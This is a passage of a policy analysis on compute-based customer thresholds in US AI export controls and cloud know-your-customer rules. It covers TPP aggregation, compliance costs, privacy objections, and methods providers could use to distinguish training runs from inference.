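It still leaves room to train some capable models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the full training of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A cluster of 757 H100s provides that many chip-hours in about five months. DeepSeek-V3 is well behind the best models of late 2026, but it was among the strongest openly available models when it came out and became the basis for DeepSeek's widely used reasoning model R1.

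These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. A developer that trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic at the same share of peak speed could perform twice as many operations per second with the same TPP, and would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over six months.

The TPP formula makes the rule somewhat stricter on training for customers who rent newer chips, unless they learn to train in 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 is rated at 54,000 because of its very fast 4-bit arithmetic, which is mostly useful for inference. In 16-bit arithmetic it is about as fast as the B200, which is rated at only 36,000. A customer limited to 222 B300s can therefore do about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of 16-bit training in 100 days, a third less than a customer with 333 B200s.

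The limits in the California bill and the two export rules compare as follows, using H100s at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak:

| Rule | What it counts | Cutoff | H100s | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Compute sufficient to train one model | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | 29,000 for 100 days | 10²⁶ |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Chips received in a calendar year | 26.9 million TPP | 1,699 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
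| Remote-access rule | Chips available to covered companies at one time | 12 million TPP | 757 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |

WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low" and expects more companies to cross it than would have crossed the Diffusion Rule's. The new threshold is lower, but the prediction seems doubtful. The Diffusion Rule's threshold would have applied to chip buyers in most of the world, while the new one applies only to computing power for companies from the listed countries. Chinese companies had no allowance under the Diffusion Rule, so the more relevant comparison for them is with the period before November, when they could rent any amount of computing power abroad, or at least believed they could.

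The cutoff is also low compared with the Bureau's earlier advice. In May 2025, the Bureau advised exporters to pay attention to data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, 757 of them draw only about one megawatt.

### Whose use counts toward the total

Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data center. Each has about 1.6 million TPP, far below the cutoff, but together they have 15.8 million. The operator's need for a license depends on whether it must add these amounts together, which the rule does not make clear, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

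The wording is ambiguous. The operative text refers to access "to or for companies," which suggests one total for all covered customers. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the control as applying to computing power for "an entity," which suggests a separate total for each. If each customer has its own total, the rule contains a true customer threshold, and every start-up in the example is exempt. If the operator has to combine the totals, the exemption applies to the data center as a whole, and a small customer's status depends on how much other customers rent. A cautious operator will probably combine them until the Bureau clarifies the rule.

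The rule is clearer about access spread across several sites. An operator must add up the access it provides across "linked data centers," which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link two sites, so a Chinese customer with 500 H100s at each has access to 1,000, which is above the cutoff. Large cloud companies routinely connect their sites this way, so Morrison Foerster suggests they consider keeping the machines that serve covered customers separate from the rest.

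None of these provisions combines a customer's rentals from unconnected operators, so a company renting 700 H100s at each of three unrelated data centers appears to be below the cutoff at all three.

Operators also have to consider their customers' customers. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau explains that compute is "for" a covered company if the data center's customer is training models for that company, taking part in training them, or providing models to it. The last condition is very broad. Suppose a Singaporean developer rents 3,000 H100s in Malaysia and sells access to its chatbot to businesses across Asia, including one in Shanghai. The developer is providing a model to a Chinese company, but only a tiny part of its computing serves that company. The operator would need to know about the Shanghai client and then decide whether to count all 3,000 chips, a small fraction of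 them, or something in between. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to rewrite their contracts to get this information.

### An older test with no minimum

A covered company that stays below 12 million TPP may still be subject to export controls. Since October 2023, US rules have required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another listed country. According to Holland & Knight, the Bureau now interprets this to include any case in which such a company remotely uses more than 50 percent of a data center's total compute.

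That test has no minimum size. If a Chinese company rents 300 of the 500 H100s in a small data center, it has less than half the amount allowed under the new cutoff but uses 60 percent of the site, so exporting those chips may have needed a license from the start. If it rents 300 H100s in a data center with 10,000, it passes both tests. Small customers are therefore most likely to be exempt at large data centers, even though the rule is meant to limit access to large amounts of computing power.

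The Bureau says the older rule always meant this, and it urges companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review says this will surprise many firms in China and Southeast Asia, which thought renting was legal. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

A covered company can exceed 12 million TPP without a license if it uses the chips only for a commercial recommender system. The rule defines this as a tool designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, based on users' past behavior or the items' features. For example, a Chinese online retailer could rent 5,000 H100s in Singapore to decide which shoes to show each shopper.

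The exclusion does not apply if the system generates new text, images, audio, video or software, or incorporates a model that does. The retailer would lose the exclusion if it added a feature that wrote a personal message about each pair of shoes. It would probably also lose it if it used some of the same chips to train a chatbot, since the access must be only for recommendations.

This is the only one of the four rules that exempts heavy users based on what they compute. The Bureau argues that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A data center cannot confirm the use from its bills, so the rule relies on a report to the Bureau listing the company's name, the aggregate TPP it receives and the checks the supplier carried out.

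### Existing customers and the 90-day deadline

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and allowed 30 days to complete shipments already on their way. Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to covered companies and want to continue have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer emphasizes that the operator must have the license by then and that a pending application is not enough.

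The rule does not define "significant volume." A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect the phrase to cover anything above 12 million TPP, and WilmerHale reads it similarly. Operators just below that cutoff therefore can't be sure they can ignore the deadline. Operators that miss the deadline face unspecified "future export restrictions," which would presumably make it harder to buy more chips.

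The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale questions whether the Bureau has authority to regulate remote access, since the Bureau had supported a bill to give it that power. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the Bureau released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

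The cutoff could still change. The rule is interim, and the Bureau is taking comments until mid-January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and the method of adding up use across sites.

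## What work does a threshold create, even for exempt customers?

A customer below a threshold has no duties under the rule, but someone, usually the compute provider, has to confirm that the customer is below it. The provider may have to collect information about customers who will never come near the threshold. Critics say this offsets much of the work an exemption should save.

### How a provider learns that a customer is small

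Suppose a rule exempts any company that holds no more than 757 H100s at a time, roughly the limit in the November 2026 rule. A provider rents 200 H100s to a logistics company. The provider can see from its own records that the account is far below the limit. If the rule treats every account separately, the provider has nothing more to do.

Under a rule like that, a company could stay below the limit by renting through several accounts, so a regulator will want providers to add up the accounts of related companies. If the logistics company has four sister companies that each rent 200 H100s, the group has 1,000 and is over the limit, although none of the five accounts looks large. The provider can discover this only by learning who owns each company. It doesn't know in advance which of its small customers have a common parent, so it has to ask all of them about their ownership, including those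 that are exempt.

The provider may also need to know who a customer is acting for. A reseller with 2,000 H100s could be serving 150 small firms or a single large one, and the provider's bills look the same in both cases. The answers go out of date as customers order more chips and companies change owners, so the provider has to keep asking.

A regulator can limit this work by telling providers to ignore the smallest accounts. Under the 757-chip limit, if providers did not question customers with fewer than 50 H100s, the rule would not affect anyone spending less than about $100,000 a month at late November prices. A group would then need at least 16 such accounts to exceed the limit unnoticed. The burden on small customers therefore depends less on the threshold's level than on how thoroughly providers must add up related accounts.

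### Checking everyone to find the foreign customers

The Commerce Department's cloud proposal of January 2024 drew detailed complaints about this kind of overhead. It exempted nobody for being small, so the groups that responded in April 2024 mostly objected to universal identity checks. A high cutoff would address only some of their objections.

The proposal required identity checks only for foreign customers, but a provider cannot tell who is foreign without checking everyone. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies such as web hosts and cloud providers, made this complaint. So did ITIF, a technology policy think tank, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*. (IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means renting out basic computing resources.) ITIF pointed out that a foreign customer could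 otherwise avoid the check by claiming to be American. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, argued that the department had no authority to require checks on purely domestic transactions, because the law behind the proposal covers only transactions with a foreign interest.

A size cutoff would remove most of this work if the provider could apply it before checking nationality. A provider with 5,000 customers, three of them above the cutoff, would need to establish the nationality of only those three.

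BSA (2024), which represents software companies including Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, suggested requiring the reports on AI training only for foreign customers with access to a "very large, and defined" amount of compute, for example 10²⁶ FLOP. It conceded that this cutoff would cover some customers using the compute for other purposes and would miss powerful smaller models. But it considered a number more objective than the department's definition of a large AI model, which depended partly on what the model might be able to do.

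A numerical threshold would also have saved providers work. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that almost any AI model could help a criminal with something, even if only by generating phone numbers to dial. Without a technical definition, providers would have had to report every foreign customer who used AI.

The exemption BSA gave as an example was very generous. The first models that Epoch AI puts above its cutoff came from American companies in 2025, so it might have produced no reports in its first year.

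BSA did not suggest the same exemption for the identity checks. It would have made little sense there, because the checks were meant to deter foreign hackers, who may need only one cheap server. BSA and the US Chamber of Commerce (Voci, 2024) both asked the department to split the proposal into separate rules for hacking and AI.

Other filings suggested exemptions that would have spared many small customers without measuring anyone's compute. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted to exempt mass-market products, those designed and priced for individuals and smaller businesses. This would be easy to administer, but it isn't clear whether the exemption would cover services that rent powerful AI chips to anyone with a credit card. Voci asked for requirements that varied with the provider's size and risk, which would help small providers but could also exempt a large customer who used one.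 It also asked for checks only on customers from countries of concern, but providers would still have to find out where every customer was from.

ITIF opposed any compute threshold, calling such thresholds arbitrary because AI capabilities keep changing. It also warned that malicious users could operate just below the threshold. These objections are about what a threshold would miss, and they don't show that it would be expensive to run.

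### What a check costs

The Commerce Department estimated that an identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, according to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition. The department expected each provider to check 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year and to spend 330 hours a year on the whole program. A thousand checks at 20 minutes each take 333 hours, so the estimate appears to leave no time for setting up or maintaining the system.

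The department's low estimate was 25 providers. The Coalition thought this implausible, since the Census Bureau counts more than 17,000 companies in the category that includes web hosting and data processing. At $39 a check, 25 providers with 100 new accounts each would spend $97,500 a year in total, while 17,000 providers with 1,000 new accounts each would spend $663 million. But many of the 17,000 companies presumably don't rent out AI chips, so a rule about large amounts of compute wouldn't affect them.

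The Coalition also argued that $39 was far too low, citing a 2022 survey of banks by Fenergo. The banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each KYC review and took 31 to 210 days to complete one. Nearly all had between 500 and 3,000 full-time employees doing this work, and most carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. That works out to roughly 20 to 240 hours of staff time per review, so the cost estimates are not obviously inflated.

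There are good reasons not to apply the bank figures directly to cloud companies. Fenergo sells compliance software to banks, so it benefits from showing that reviews are slow and expensive. Banks also have to look for signs of money laundering, which takes more work than confirming a customer's identity. But Voci points out that banks have international standards for verifying identity and cloud companies do not, which could make a cloud company's check harder. The Coalition itself doubted that bank rules were a useful comparison when it discussed whether the checks would work.

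Even if a check costs as much as the banks' most expensive reviews, that cost is small compared with what a large customer spends on compute. The table below compares the two estimates with what customers would pay for H100s at $2.95 an hour.

| Customer | Rental bill | $39 check | $4,500 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 for four hours | $12 | 3.3 times the bill | 381 times the bill |
| 64 H100s for a year | $1.7 million | 0.002% | 0.3% |
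| 757 H100s for a year | $20 million | 0.0002% | 0.02% |
| H100s for a GPT-4-scale run | $43 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

For a customer buying one chip, even the government's estimate of the cost of a review is more than three times the value of the sale, which is a strong argument against universal checks. For a customer near a high threshold, the cost of a review is negligible, though a 210-day wait for it would matter.

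Setup costs are more significant. One member of the Coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to start an identity program. A provider that rented out 500 H100s all year at the late November price would take in about $13 million, and $1 million is about 8 percent of that.

However, most of that estimate seems to be for rebuilding an automatic sign-up process to verify identity documents from every new customer. Under a high threshold, the provider could leave sign-up unchanged and have an employee check the few customers who approach the limit. Small providers might not need even those checks. A rule could exempt a company with 500 H100s in total based on capacity alone, because it could not rent 758 to any customer.

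Mid-sized providers probably have the most to complain about. A company with 5,000 H100s is large enough to host a customer above the November 2026 cutoff, so it needs procedures for such a customer even if it never has one.

### Privacy and confidentiality

Several of the privacy objections are much weaker under a high cutoff. CCIA warned that providers would accumulate personal data about Americans as well as foreigners, violating state privacy laws and European rules that bar companies from collecting more than they need. ITIF expected hackers to target providers for their scanned identity documents. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared for people under repressive governments who rely on anonymous internet services. But customers who rent thousands of chips are nearly always companies, so a provider would hold ownership records for a few dozen companies instead of passports for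 millions of people.

A cloud provider could break the law by reporting even one customer to the government. BSA argued that the proposal would violate the Stored Communications Act, which generally forbids cloud companies to give customer records to the government without legal process. The government needs a subpoena for basic details such as a customer's name, address and means of payment, a court order for other records, and a warrant for the content of communications.

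BSA proposed that foreign customers report to the government themselves when they gain access to the threshold amount of compute. The provider would only check that they had filed the notice. This seems workable for an honest company, and it would keep the provider out of its customers' affairs. It is less useful against a company that conceals its nationality, because the provider wouldn't know to look for a notice.

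The Stored Communications Act also has an exception for disclosures the customer consents to. BSA did not think any of the Act's exceptions fit the proposal. But a provider could perhaps write consent into its contracts with its largest customers, who already negotiate their terms individually.

Large customers also worry about confidentiality. ITIF argued that foreign companies don't want the US government to know how they use cloud services, since this may involve trade secrets. Competitors could also benefit from knowing that a company has rented 29,000 chips for three months. BSA's idea of limiting reports to the amount of compute would reduce this problem. It would also address BSA and the Coalition's complaint that providers cannot see what their customers are running, because providers need only their billing records to report a total.

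### Lost foreign business

The critics expected foreign customers to leave American cloud companies for competitors that asked fewer questions. BSA objected in particular to making new customers wait for verification before they could use their accounts. Voci worried most about Europe, where some governments already favored local providers, and about Chinese companies selling cloud services below cost in poorer countries.

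A high cutoff would exempt nearly all foreign customers from checks. The few above it often have to reserve chips well in advance, so a check need not delay them. But these customers are worth so much to a provider that losing one would cost far more than checking it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought corporate customers would be especially likely to leave, because they consider information about their owners sensitive.

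This objection is weaker against the November 2026 rule, which applies to American chips anywhere outside the United States, whoever owns the data center. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule may still cover chips built into foreign-made equipment. A Chinese company would not avoid the rule by moving from an American-owned data center in Malaysia to a Malaysian-owned one with the same Nvidia chips. It could still switch to a data center with Chinese chips, or apparently to one inside the United States.

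### Customers who lie

All these groups except BSA argued that identity checks would fail against the people they were meant to stop. ITIF expected those people to use stolen payment details, hide behind shell companies or buy verified accounts. CCIA cited the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president and had warned that the market for false identities would grow to meet demand. The committee concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. This was a judgment, since the committee said it had not been briefed on any rigorous studies of the alternatives.

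These arguments were about hackers, and they apply less well to companies training large models. Voci describes hackers who set up servers quickly and abandon them when someone notices. A stolen credit card may be enough for that. A developer that needs thousands of chips for months has to deal with the provider's staff throughout, which would expose most false identities.

A real company acting for someone else is a more serious problem. The shell companies ITIF mentions can have genuine registration papers, directors and bank accounts. If US investigators are right about the Singapore company Megaspeed, just confirming its identity would have revealed little. Finding out who is behind such a customer takes the slow, expensive kind of review. A high threshold makes these reviews affordable by reducing their number, but it doesn't guarantee that they succeed.

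### Measuring use under the November 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule exempts small customers below a cutoff, but operators must first measure those customers' use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says operators will have to devise a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across their entire customer base, and advises them to document their method.

Ordinary bills are not enough to show whether a customer is below the cutoff, because the cutoff applies to chips available at one time. A bill for 360,000 H100-hours in a 30-day month could mean 500 chips all month, which is below the cutoff, or 1,000 chips for half the month, which is above it. The provider's detailed usage logs should show which it was. But the rule refers to "access," so a cautious operator would count 1,000 chips for a customer whose contract allows up to 1,000, even if the customer never uses more than 300.

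Operators also have to add up TPP across different types of chip. A covered company with 400 H100s and 170 B200s has about half the permitted amount of each, but together they total 12.45 million TPP, which is over the limit.

This work is mostly a matter of software, and the usual reply that providers already meter their customers is a fairly good one. That reply is weaker when providers also have to find out which customers belong together. Billing systems record who pays for an account, and the payer may be a subsidiary, a reseller or a university department. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends that operators track compute for each "customer group" across linked sites, which they can only do if they know which customers form a group.

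### Which small customers have to answer questions?

An operator would have the least work if it could check size first and ask about nationality only when a customer group had more than 12 million TPP. This works only if each covered company has its own total, and the rule is unclear on that. Katten's advice to track each group is consistent with separate totals.

If the operator has to combine all covered companies into one total, it needs to check the nationality of small customers too, though perhaps not of every one. Suppose a data center has 10,000 H100s and no links to other sites. If the operator checks the customers who hold 9,300 of the chips and finds no covered companies, the remaining 700 chips cannot exceed the cutoff, even if covered companies rent all of them. An operator that starts with its largest customers could therefore avoid checking many of the smallest.

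Chip sellers might not accept this. The Bureau expects their records to show whether a foreign data center's customers have owners in the listed countries, according to National Law Review. In 2024, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own certifications. The November rule puts much more pressure on companies to investigate, and a cautious seller may ask about every customer, regardless of size.

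A change of ownership can also bring an existing customer under the rule. If a Chinese company buys a Singaporean start-up that rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand, the start-up's ultimate parent is now in China. The data center would then apparently need a license to keep serving the start-up, even though nothing in the start-up's usage records would have changed.

### Seeing past the direct customer

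Intermediaries cause the most difficulty because the operator's records don't show who their clients are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that even an operator's customers may have to change their contracts with their own clients. A software company that itself rents the chips could therefore have to ask its users where their parent companies are based, even though those users may never have heard of the data center.

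Resellers have a commercial reason to refuse to share their customer lists. In 2024, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition described these lists as closely guarded assets and warned that sharing them would harm resellers, since the provider could use them to sell directly to the resellers' clients. A reseller could instead give the operator only the total TPP it supplies to covered companies, and perhaps have an outside auditor confirm it. It is unclear whether the Bureau would accept this.

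A high cutoff helps here too, because a reseller with 100 H100s from an operator cannot supply anyone with more than 100 of that operator's chips. If each company has its own total, the operator can concentrate on resellers large enough to serve a customer above the limit. Katten likewise suggests watching large dedicated clusters, opaque resellers, affiliates under Chinese control and capacity spread over linked sites.

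The rule creates work for lenders as well as for operators and their customers. Katten advises banks that finance data centers to examine compliance with the rule before lending and to treat violations as a possible event of default. The exemption for recommender systems is also uncertain. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau says that operators serving such systems may continue for 90 days but then need a license, which seems to contradict the exemption. Katten recommends confirming that the exemption is available before relying on it.

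### When exempt customers lose service

Providers also have reason to be stricter than a rule requires. According to BSA, the 2024 proposal would have exposed them to civil penalties of $250,000 or more per violation and up to 20 years in prison for criminal violations. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition predicted that responsible companies would respond by checking more than they had to.

Something similar could happen under the November 2026 rule. Katten recommends that data center contracts prohibit use and resale involving the listed countries, and give the operator the right to audit customers and cut them off. These terms would apply to customers of any size. A Chinese start-up that wants 20 H100s is far below the cutoff and may be legal to serve, but an operator could easily decide that the rental income, about $43,000 a month, is not worth the investigation.

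## Does heavy use of compute show that a customer is training a large model?

A customer threshold measures how much compute a company buys, not how the company uses it. A company above the threshold may be answering users' questions, running hundreds of small experiments, recommending videos or simulating the weather. Providers can often tell these uses apart without reading a customer's code, but they need more information than the bill contains. If a developer trains on its own machines, there is no bill to examine.

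### Two customers with the same bill

Suppose two companies each rent 10,000 H100s for 100 days from the same provider. Each uses 24 million chip-hours and pays about $71 million at the late November price. One company trains a single language model at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, which takes 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than GPT-4 took. The other company does no training and uses its chips to run a chatbot on an openly available model it downloaded.

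If the provider converts chip-hours to FLOP by assuming that every customer's chips run at 40 percent of peak speed, both customers cross a GPT-4-scale threshold after 61 days. That probably overstates the chatbot company's total, because inference usually reaches a smaller share of peak speed than training does, as Denain and Wu note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). If the chatbot company's chips run at 10 percent of peak, it performs only a quarter of the operations the provider records. The error could be larger for a scientific simulation that needs 64-bit arithmetic, since an H100 is about 15 times slower at 64 bits than at 16.

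Customers like the chatbot company are not rare. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest probably goes to smaller language-model companies, inference with openly available models, image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommender systems. Outside estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that Meta used about half its AI chips for recommender systems in mid-2025.

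### How developers divide their compute

Even the companies that train the largest models use most of their compute for other things. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. About $500 million, or 7 percent of the total, went to the final training runs that produced the models it released. Most of the R&D money was spent on experiments, synthetic training data and basic research.

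Denain and Wu used the stock market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to check whether OpenAI was unusual in spending only a minority of its R&D budget on final training runs. It apparently was not, since both companies did the same, although each spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Final runs as a share of R&D | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
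| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $8–9 billion | No estimate | $7–8 billion |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | No estimate | $2.7 billion |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | No estimate |
| Z.ai | Second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | No estimate |

The MiniMax share is especially uncertain because it depends heavily on one video model whose training compute Denain and Wu had to guess. Without the company's video models, the share would be about 12 percent. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic rely on press reports of Anthropic's projections.

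OpenAI's spending on inference grew faster than its spending on R&D between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. Its compute bill for 2025 was $16 billion, according to media reports. An even split would mean $8 billion for inference, more than four times the 2024 figure, while R&D spending less than doubled. If inference also grows faster than R&D at other developers, a large compute bill will become weaker evidence of training each year.

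A company's compute spending can rise while its largest training run gets smaller. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI.

Denain and Wu's shares imply that a company spends about four to ten times as much on R&D as on its final runs. Egan and Heim's 2023 estimate was lower, at two to four times, but it covered only the computation behind one system. Denain and Wu counted dollars for all of a company's R&D, including research that may only benefit later models. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the multiple would be lower in FLOP than in dollars.

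However, a provider also bills for idle hours, so the higher multiple is probably the better guide to its records. If a developer's R&D totals 10²⁶ FLOP in those records, its final training runs might account for only 1.0 to 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, perhaps spread over several models.

### What a provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined what providers could learn about a customer's work without looking at its code or data. Billing records show the type and number of chips, how the provider has linked them, and how long the customer holds them. A customer can hardly falsify any of this. Providers also monitor power use and the traffic between machines to keep their equipment running. Some measure how busy each chip's processing cores and memory are. Six providers, large and small, said in interviews that they often collect such technical data to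 improve their services.

Providers normally don't inspect a customer's code, training data or model, so they can't confirm which model the customer is running or what data it was trained on. Heim and colleagues hope that secure areas built into newer chips will eventually let customers prove these facts without revealing anything else, but developers have not yet shown that this works at scale.

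The technical data is useful because large training runs and inference organize chips differently. In a training run, thousands of chips work on the same model at once. After each batch of examples, they combine their results, adjust the parameters and start the next batch together, which requires very fast links among all of them. For inference, a copy of the model usually fits on a small group of chips. A company with many users runs many copies, which don't need to communicate with each other.

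*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security, lists signs that a cluster is being used for training or for inference. A training cluster exchanges little data with the outside world, while an inference cluster sends a steady stream of short messages to many internet addresses. Inference activity tends to drop at night, when users are asleep. During training, nearly every chip shows similar activity at the same moment.

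In the example above, the provider might know which company is training a model before either starts using its chips. The company training a model would ask for 10,000 chips on one fast network. The chatbot company could accept 20 groups of 500 chips in different cities, and would probably prefer some of them close to its users.

Network traffic can also help distinguish one large training run from several small ones. If a customer's 10,000 chips form ten groups that never exchange data, they are not all training one model. The distinction matters for customers with large R&D budgets, since most of their training may consist of experiments far below any model threshold.

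These signs work best for training that is one long pass through a large body of text. Developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Producing the attempts is inference, so some of the chips in a training run may behave much like chips serving a model to the public. The lack of outside traffic would still be a clue that the customer is training. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that the signs would change as algorithms and hardware did, and that providers would need to keep updating their methods.

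### How accurate are these methods?

Heim and Egan argued that providers could identify large training runs reliably, but they had no measurements. Heim and colleagues cited software that sorted AI jobs by the type of model with 95 percent accuracy, using technical data from more than 3,000 jobs. That is a different task from distinguishing training from inference. Researchers in such studies had also mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, so the results might not apply to a commercial data center.

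Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 language models or did one of 25 other jobs. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters, a step that inference lacks. Power drops because this step is limited mainly by the speed of the chip's memory.

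Ordinary providers don't have such probes but may not need them. Gargiulo and Kulp report that Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached an average accuracy of 98.2 percent using once-a-second readings that Nvidia chips already supply, such as power, temperature and clock speed. A provider could collect these readings from its own machines.

Both methods take their readings at the chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one power meter for a whole site would be enough. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly steady load from hour to hour, often lasting days or months, and inference as irregular. But about once a second during training, power rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results. Kimpson and colleagues wrote software to follow this cycle as it speeds up and slows down.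 In simulations, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute period, a site with no large training run would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that combines the evidence from successive periods. It produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

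None of these results comes from a real data center yet, and the simulation of inference relies on the researchers' own assumptions. Some other workloads have a similar rhythm, including large batches of inference that process many requests in step. The method reveals little about a training run's size. A permitted small run could trigger the same alarm as a forbidden large one, so a regulator would still have to estimate total compute some other way.

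In all three studies, accuracy was lower against at least some attempts to disguise training.

A compute threshold and software that detects training work much better together than either does alone, because even accurate software would wrongly flag many customers if a provider applied it to everyone. Suppose a provider has 2,000 customers with AI chips, five of whom are training large models, and the software wrongly flags 3 percent of the others. It would flag about 60 customers by mistake. If the provider first excluded everyone below a high threshold and had 25 customers left, including those five, it would expect fewer than one mistake.

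### Developers that are nobody's customer

The methods above depend on someone other than the developer running the data center, but many of the largest developers run their own. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to roughly five million H100s, and Meta about 10 percent. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, had the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s at its two Colossus sites in Memphis. As of May 2026, it planned to expand Colossus 2 alone to the equivalent of about 1.4 million.

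Google is a cloud company as well as a developer. About half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares the other half with products such as recommender systems. (The cloud half also includes some inference with DeepMind's models for business customers.)

Epoch AI also estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

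| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google and other cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together account for about 52 percent of the compute used by these five developers, so a rule limited to outside cloud customers would have missed roughly half of it. The estimate is rough because DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, and Meta had begun to rent some capacity from other companies.

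A rule for cloud customers can also begin to cover a machine as soon as its owner rents it out. While xAI used Colossus 1 for its own work, the site had no outside customer. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent the whole site, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic. A customer threshold could then apply to the same chips.

This gap matters a great deal for a rule meant to find every very large training run, including American ones. It matters much less for export controls, because the companies the US government wants to restrict already can't legally buy the best chips without a license.

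Most proposals to close the gap for internal computing treat a company as its own compute provider. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could monitor their internal use and keep the same records as a cloud company. They thought this would probably need new legal authority, since the 2021 executive order behind the cloud proposal covered only companies that rent out computing. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape a rule by labeling its computing as internal.

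An independent provider has some reason to report a customer honestly, but a developer with its own data center would be checking itself, and it has a strong reason to hide a run that would bring extra duties. Heim and colleagues see a milder version of this problem where a cloud company has a close financial partnership with a developer, as Microsoft has with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. They suggest rewards or protection for whistleblowers, inspections, licenses for compute providers, and a government register of who owns advanced chips.

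The 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, more directly required owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' size and location, and developers to report their own large training runs. Neither requirement depended on anyone being a customer. The order did not specify how the government would verify the reports.

The readings from a chip reach an inspector through software that the data center's operator controls, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a dishonest operator could invent them or replay old ones. An inspector's own probe would avoid this problem but would require access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. A less intrusive option could be a meter on the building's power supply, if it works as well in practice as in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations.

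### When is it enough to start an inquiry?

Supporters of customer thresholds can reply that heavy compute use doesn't have to prove that a customer is training a large model. Egan and Heim describe usage figures as preliminary indicators that should lead to further checks, and their later comment to the Bureau calls total use a "first filter."

This reply is convincing if the review is only an identity check with a few questions. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider ask a large customer what it plans to do, compare the answer with the technical data, and investigate further only if the two don't match. The chatbot company in the example would say it was running a chatbot, and its user traffic would support that. The company training a model might have to prove that it had notified the government, if the law required this. A review would cost a negligible amount compared with either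 company's bill, and neither company would have to stop work while it answered.

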